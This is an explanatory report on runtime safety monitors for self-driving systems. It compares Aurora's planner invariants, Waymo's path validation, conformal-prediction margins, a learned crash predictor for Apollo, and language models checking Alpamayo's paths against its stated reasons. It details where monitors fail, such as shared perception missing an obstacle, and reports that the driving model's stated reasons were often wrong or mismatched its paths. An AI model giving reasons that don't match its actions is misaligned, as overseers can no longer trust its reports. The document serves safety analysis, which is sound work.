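Chris Urmson, who runs the driverless-lorry company Aurora, made a similar argument earlier in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024). A network trained on human driving copies people who roll through stop signs, so its developers add code to the output to make the car stop, then more code for the next fault. Urmson expected that no system sold as end-to-end would be end-to-end in practice.

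### Rules inside the planner

Aurora builds its rules into the choice of path. Cameras, radar and two kinds of lidar feed its perception software, which works out what is around the lorry. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains what the planner does next:

1. It proposes a broad set of paths, leaving out any that the lorry couldn't physically drive.
2. It scores each path with a function learned mainly from expert human drivers.
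3. It applies rules, which Aurora calls invariants, as part of the same ranking.
4. The lorry starts to follow the highest-ranked path, and the planner repeats the process many times a second.

The invariants include stopping at red lights and not leaving the roadway. Others cover events so rare that even expert drivers have no practice with them, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway.

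The learned score is a reward R, which the method links to the probability that an expert would choose a path:

P(path) = e^R(path) / Σ e^R,

where the sum runs over all the proposed paths. Training adjusts R until the paths that people actually drove come out as the most probable. Suppose four in five recorded drivers roll through a certain stop sign and the fifth stops. Rolling then earns a reward about 1.4 higher than stopping, because e^1.4 is about 4. Since the planner takes the highest-ranked path, a lorry without a stop-sign rule would roll through every time, not four times in five. An invariant can exclude the rolling path however high its reward.

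When a path breaks an invariant, the lorry can take another path. This is far more permissive than the monitor on Carnegie Mellon's unmanned vehicle, which could only stop the vehicle. But Bagnell doesn't explain whether a violation excludes a path or only lowers its rank, or what happens if every proposed path breaks an invariant. In that case, the lorry needs a separate fallback if violations exclude paths, but if they only lower a path's rank, it takes the least bad one, as it would with a rulebook.

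The invariants also aren't a separate checker in Koopman and Wagner's sense, because they are part of the planner they constrain and use the same perception. Bagnell notes that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a meaningful notion of a roadway. Having one is an advantage over a pure end-to-end network, but if the software puts the edge of the road in the wrong place, the lorry can obey the rule and still leave the road.

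According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the software also constantly assesses the range and quality of sensor signals. If dirt or rain degrades a sensor, the system cleans it with air and washer fluid. If conditions remain poor, the lorry slows down, and in severe cases it looks for a safe place to pull over.

Slowing down helps because a slower lorry can stop within a shorter sensor range. At 75 mph (121 km/h), the top of Aurora's speed range, a lorry needs about 220 metres to stop if it responds in one second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Aurora says its best lidar has a range of more than 450 metres. If the usable range fell to 150 metres, the lorry would have to be travelling at about 60 mph or less to stop within it.

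Aurora calls its approach "Verifiable AI", and Urmson calls it the only safe and viable one. A red-light rule written in code is easier to inspect than one learned from examples. But neither Urmson nor Bagnell reports how often the invariants overrule the learned ranking, or how often a lorry still breaks one, so readers have only Aurora's word that the invariants work on the road.

### Checking a finished path

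Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise between a pure end-to-end network and separate programs. Parts of the model exchange learned numbers, which carry a lot of detail and let engineers train the whole model together. The model also produces a compact description of objects, their attributes and the road layout that people can understand, and Waymo uses it to validate safety while the car is driving.

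In this kind of check, the model uses sensor data to produce a path and a list of objects, and ordinary code compares the two. The code can reject a path that crosses a pedestrian's predicted position or enters a closed lane. The car then needs another path or a safe way to stop. Waymo calls its validation "powerful", but outsiders can't judge that without knowing the rules, how often paths are rejected and what the car does after a rejection. The school-bus violations show that a car can break a rule even when the rule is explicitly written into its software.

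At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described an arrangement with two complete driving systems. The learned system, Alpamayo, runs alongside a conventional one that engineers can trace step by step. An evaluator checks whether Alpamayo can handle the situation with confidence, and if not, the car switches to the conventional system instead of stopping. Huang was presenting a product and gave no test results. The safety of the arrangement depends on how often the evaluator wrongly leaves Alpamayo in control.

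A more definite test is whether the vehicle would hit anyone on its planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) mentions a research system called Argus that compares an end-to-end planner's path with the predicted movements of nearby road users. If it finds a hazard, it hands control to a fallback controller.

A working backup can hide a fault in the planner it protects. Motional, a robotaxi developer, tested an experimental learned planner with CW-Net, a tool that displays which concepts the planner is using. The car detected a cyclist and stopped correctly, but CW-Net showed that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. Later analysis found that a safety backup system had applied the brakes. Anyone watching only the car's movements would have credited the planner, so developers need to record which component caused each stop.

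### When neither component sees the object

A rule-based checker can approve a path that leads to a collision, even if its rule against hitting things and the code enforcing it are correct, when the perception software misses an obstacle. Suppose a steel girder lies across the road and the perception software reports clear tarmac. The planner proposes driving on. The checker finds no detected objects in the path and approves it, and the car hits the girder.

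A checker that uses the driving software's perception can catch bad decisions about objects the software has detected, but it can't catch a path that would hit an object the software missed. Aurora's roadway rule has this weakness, and so does Waymo's validation to the extent that its object list comes from the model that produced the path. NVIDIA's second system helps only if it detects objects separately.

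A checker with its own sensors can catch obstacles that the driving software misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driving software misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the checker misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. But if a tenth of the driving software's misses happen in conditions that also blind the checker, such as thick fog, both miss about one in 92,000. If the checker instead relies on the driving software's object list, it misses the same obstacles, so the rate stays at one in 10,000.

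The Volvo braking system that Uber had switched off in Tempe had its own sensors and would very probably have made the impact less severe. But neither Volvo's simulation nor the later track test measured how often a second set of sensors would stop the car unnecessarily.

Adding sensors doesn't by itself make the checker independent of the planner. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls having several types of sensor "indispensable", and Aurora uses radar partly because it works better than cameras or lidar in rain and fog. Combining sensor types can help both companies miss fewer objects. But if software merges all the signals into one picture before the planner and the checker receive it, a fault in the merging affects both.

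A simpler detector, such as the lidar threshold that Jackson and colleagues describe, is easier to verify and less likely to share the main software's faults, but it may be unable to tell a motorcycle from falling snow. Even with reliable detection, a simple rule about nearby objects may not separate safe paths from dangerous ones.

Yu and colleagues tested such a rule in a simulator on paths from Alpamayo 1.5. It raised an alarm if any road user was inside the region the car could reach within two seconds, a strip that widened by up to 6 metres on each side. It caught only 4 of 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 33 of 91 safe ones. Because the rule checks everywhere the car could go rather than its planned path, it raises an alarm about a car passing safely in the next lane but misses a planned turn into the kerb. The researchers call it a simple reference point, and a better-designed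 rule would probably perform better.

### Allowing for uncertainty

Another answer is to keep the shared perception but subtract a margin for its errors. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) set this margin with conformal prediction, a statistical method that bases it on past errors. They used a network to estimate quantities such as the clearance in front of a vehicle. On 1,066 recorded traffic scenarios that they had kept out of training, they measured how far the network overestimated safety. For a 90% guarantee, they put the errors in order and took the 961st smallest as the margin q. The monitor certifies a moment as safe only if

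estimate − q ≥ 0.

For example, if q is 0.82 and the estimate is 1.5, the monitor certifies the moment as safe. If the estimate is 0.5, the state is uncertain, which corresponds to the gap between Koopman's safe and unsafe regions.

The safety rules remain explicit. An operator can combine conditions with "and" or "or", as in "the front and both sides have been clear throughout the last 0.4 seconds". For "and", the monitor takes the lowest of the conditions' scores, and for "or" the highest, so the operator can change the rule without retraining the network.

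Hoxha and colleagues compared two ways of handling time. In the first, a network estimated seven quantities at the present moment, and software stored and combined the results. In the second, a network directly estimated 70 summaries of the recent past, such as the lowest clearance over several steps. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the first method needed a smaller margin over very short periods. Over 16 steps, it needed a margin of 2.25, compared with 0.56 for the second, because it had to allow for the worst error at any of those steps. It certified the front as clear at 60% of moments, compared with 87% for the second, although the front was clear essentially all the time.

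The tests on recorded traffic show that a network can meet a 90% guarantee and still certify many unsafe moments as safe. For one safety rule, which the traffic satisfied at 96% of moments, the second network certified 85% of all moments as safe, including 31.9% of the unsafe ones. Unsafe moments were rare enough that these errors did not break the guarantee.

A stricter version of the guarantee covers a whole 8.8-second scenario instead of one random moment. It raised the margin for the same rule from 2.11 to 6.02. The monitor then certified no unsafe moments, but it certified only 52% of all moments. A car that braked whenever it lacked a certificate would brake almost half the time. The traffic satisfied a combination of three rules 34% of the time, but the same network certified that combination for 2.6% of moments under the weaker guarantee and for none under the stricter one.

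Wider margins don't solve the girder problem either. The researchers drew their overhead images from recorded positions, not from the output of a live sensor that had missed something. In real use, a margin could account for missed objects only if the calibration data included them, correctly labelled from another source. Even then, a 90% margin may not cover errors that affect fewer than one scenario in ten. The guarantee also holds only if new traffic resembles the calibration scenarios.

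### A monitor that learns from its mistakes

Some researchers replace the envelope with a learned prediction of danger. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a car would be in a collision within three seconds. The network reads the messages between the perception, prediction, planning and control programs in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The team ran Apollo in the CARLA simulator on a motorway with cars cutting in and at a junction with crossing traffic.

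After training the network on six hours of random runs in each situation, the team improved it in a loop:

1. They compared its predictions with what had happened in every run and calculated the average error.
2. They chose an earlier run and created a new one, more often a close variation if the network had made large or very uneven errors on similar runs.
3. After every 20 new runs, they retrained the network and recalculated all the errors.

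After six more hours, the network detected more of the moments before a collision. The table compares the network with two explicit rules, time to collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The team set the alarm thresholds with a target of false alarms in 5% of safe moments.

| Monitor | Dangerous moments detected, motorway | Dangerous moments detected, junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35.0% |
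| RSS | 0% | 2.0% |
| Learned, before the loop | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Learned, after the loop | 56.4% | 75.0% |

The comparison puts RSS at a disadvantage because RSS is supposed to act early, but a moment counted as dangerous only in the last three seconds before a collision. A warning four seconds before would count as a false alarm. On the motorway, the learned monitor also gave its first warning a median of 4.2 seconds before the crash, so many of its useful warnings counted against it.

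The monitor's real false alarms are a bigger problem. Before the loop, it warned of all 25 motorway crashes in the test set, but the published precision implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 crash-free runs. At the junction, it did so in 26 of 33 crash-free runs. The runs were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms. But a car that braked hard at each false alarm would create the risk of rear-end collisions that worried Uber.

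Cheng and colleagues kept Apollo's real perception errors in the test instead of giving Apollo perfect information from the simulator. The monitor can learn that certain patterns, such as an object that appears and disappears, often come before a crash. But it has no sensors of its own, so if Apollo never detects an object and nothing else in Apollo's messages is unusual, the monitor can't learn to recognize the danger.

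### Checking a path against the stated reason

Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short reason, such as slowing down because a traffic light is red, before it produces a path covering the next 6.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues treat that reason as a specification and test whether the path satisfies it.

One study collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from simulated drives and judged them by hand. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. Reasons for staying in the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes in only 16 of 42. Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

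To automate the comparison, the team gave a language model the reason and a description of the path. Raw coordinates can be misleading. In one case, Alpamayo's stated plan was to nudge left around a bin on a right-hand bend, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. Relative to the centre of the curving lane, the path moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matched the plan. Adding such measurements from a map improved the results with all four models the team tried as judges.

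The table compares some of the monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable reasons.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths caught (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second distance rule | 4 | 33 | Not reported |
| Fixed list of phrases and movements | 2 | 20 | 0.002 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with lane data | 7 | 18 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with lane data | 7 | 21 | 3.75 seconds |
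| Jev 1.14 with lane data | 7 | 38 | 0.10 seconds |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, so DeepSeek could check only about one plan in 38. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, was nearly fast enough but raised about twice as many false alarms as Opus. Even a perfect comparison of paths with their reasons would have raised 19 false alarms, because many mismatches are harmless. It would also have missed the two unsafe paths that matched their reasons. The differences between the monitors are uncertain because there were only nine unsafe paths. However, on 15 further unsafe paths, the language models with lane data caught 7 to 10 and the distance rule caught 4.

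This method is especially vulnerable to the shared-input problem. If Alpamayo fails to detect the girder, outputs "the road is clear" as its reason and drives on, the path matches the reason even though the reason is wrong. The researchers removed unreliable reasons by hand before testing the monitors, but nobody can do this while the car is driving.

### What a learned judgement costs

Engineers can check an explicit rule line by line. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer placed between a possibly faulty cruise control and the car. Its rule is to keep the car more than 10 metres behind the vehicle in front. In the paper's example, the cruise control issues a command to accelerate when the gap is 95 metres. The enforcer delays the command until the gap reaches 100 metres, inserts a command to hold the speed when the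 gap shrinks again, blocks a later command to accelerate, and finally inserts a command to slow down. An engineer can trace each intervention to a condition in the model.

Even with this kind of verification, the rule itself can be a bad one. The example assumes that the vehicle in front travels at a constant 50 km/h. A car 11 metres behind it at the same speed obeys the rule, but in the enforcer's model the car can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. If the vehicle in front braked at 8 metres per second squared, the car would need a gap of about 20 metres to avoid a collision, even if it responded instantly. A reviewer can at least find this mistake by reading the assumptions.

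Nobody can review a learned monitor that way. The one for Apollo is tiny by current standards, with about 25,000 parameters, but engineers still have to estimate its error rate from tests, as they do for the driving software. Each round of retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Engineers can't use Littlewood and Rushby's bound either, because nobody can plausibly claim that such a monitor is perfect. For the monitor for changing rules, engineers can verify the logic but have only statistical evidence for the estimates it uses.

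How much a learned monitor's mistakes matter depends on what its alarms trigger. In Yu and colleagues' study, language models with a strict threshold were right in 77% to 88% of their alarms about mismatched paths, but they caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. With a loose threshold, they caught at least 88%, but more than half the alarms were false. The researchers suggest using the strict setting to trigger a fallback manoeuvre and the loose one to log plans for engineers to review later. An explicit rule with its own sensors is a better basis for emergency braking, and the learned monitor can help engineers find cases the rule misses.
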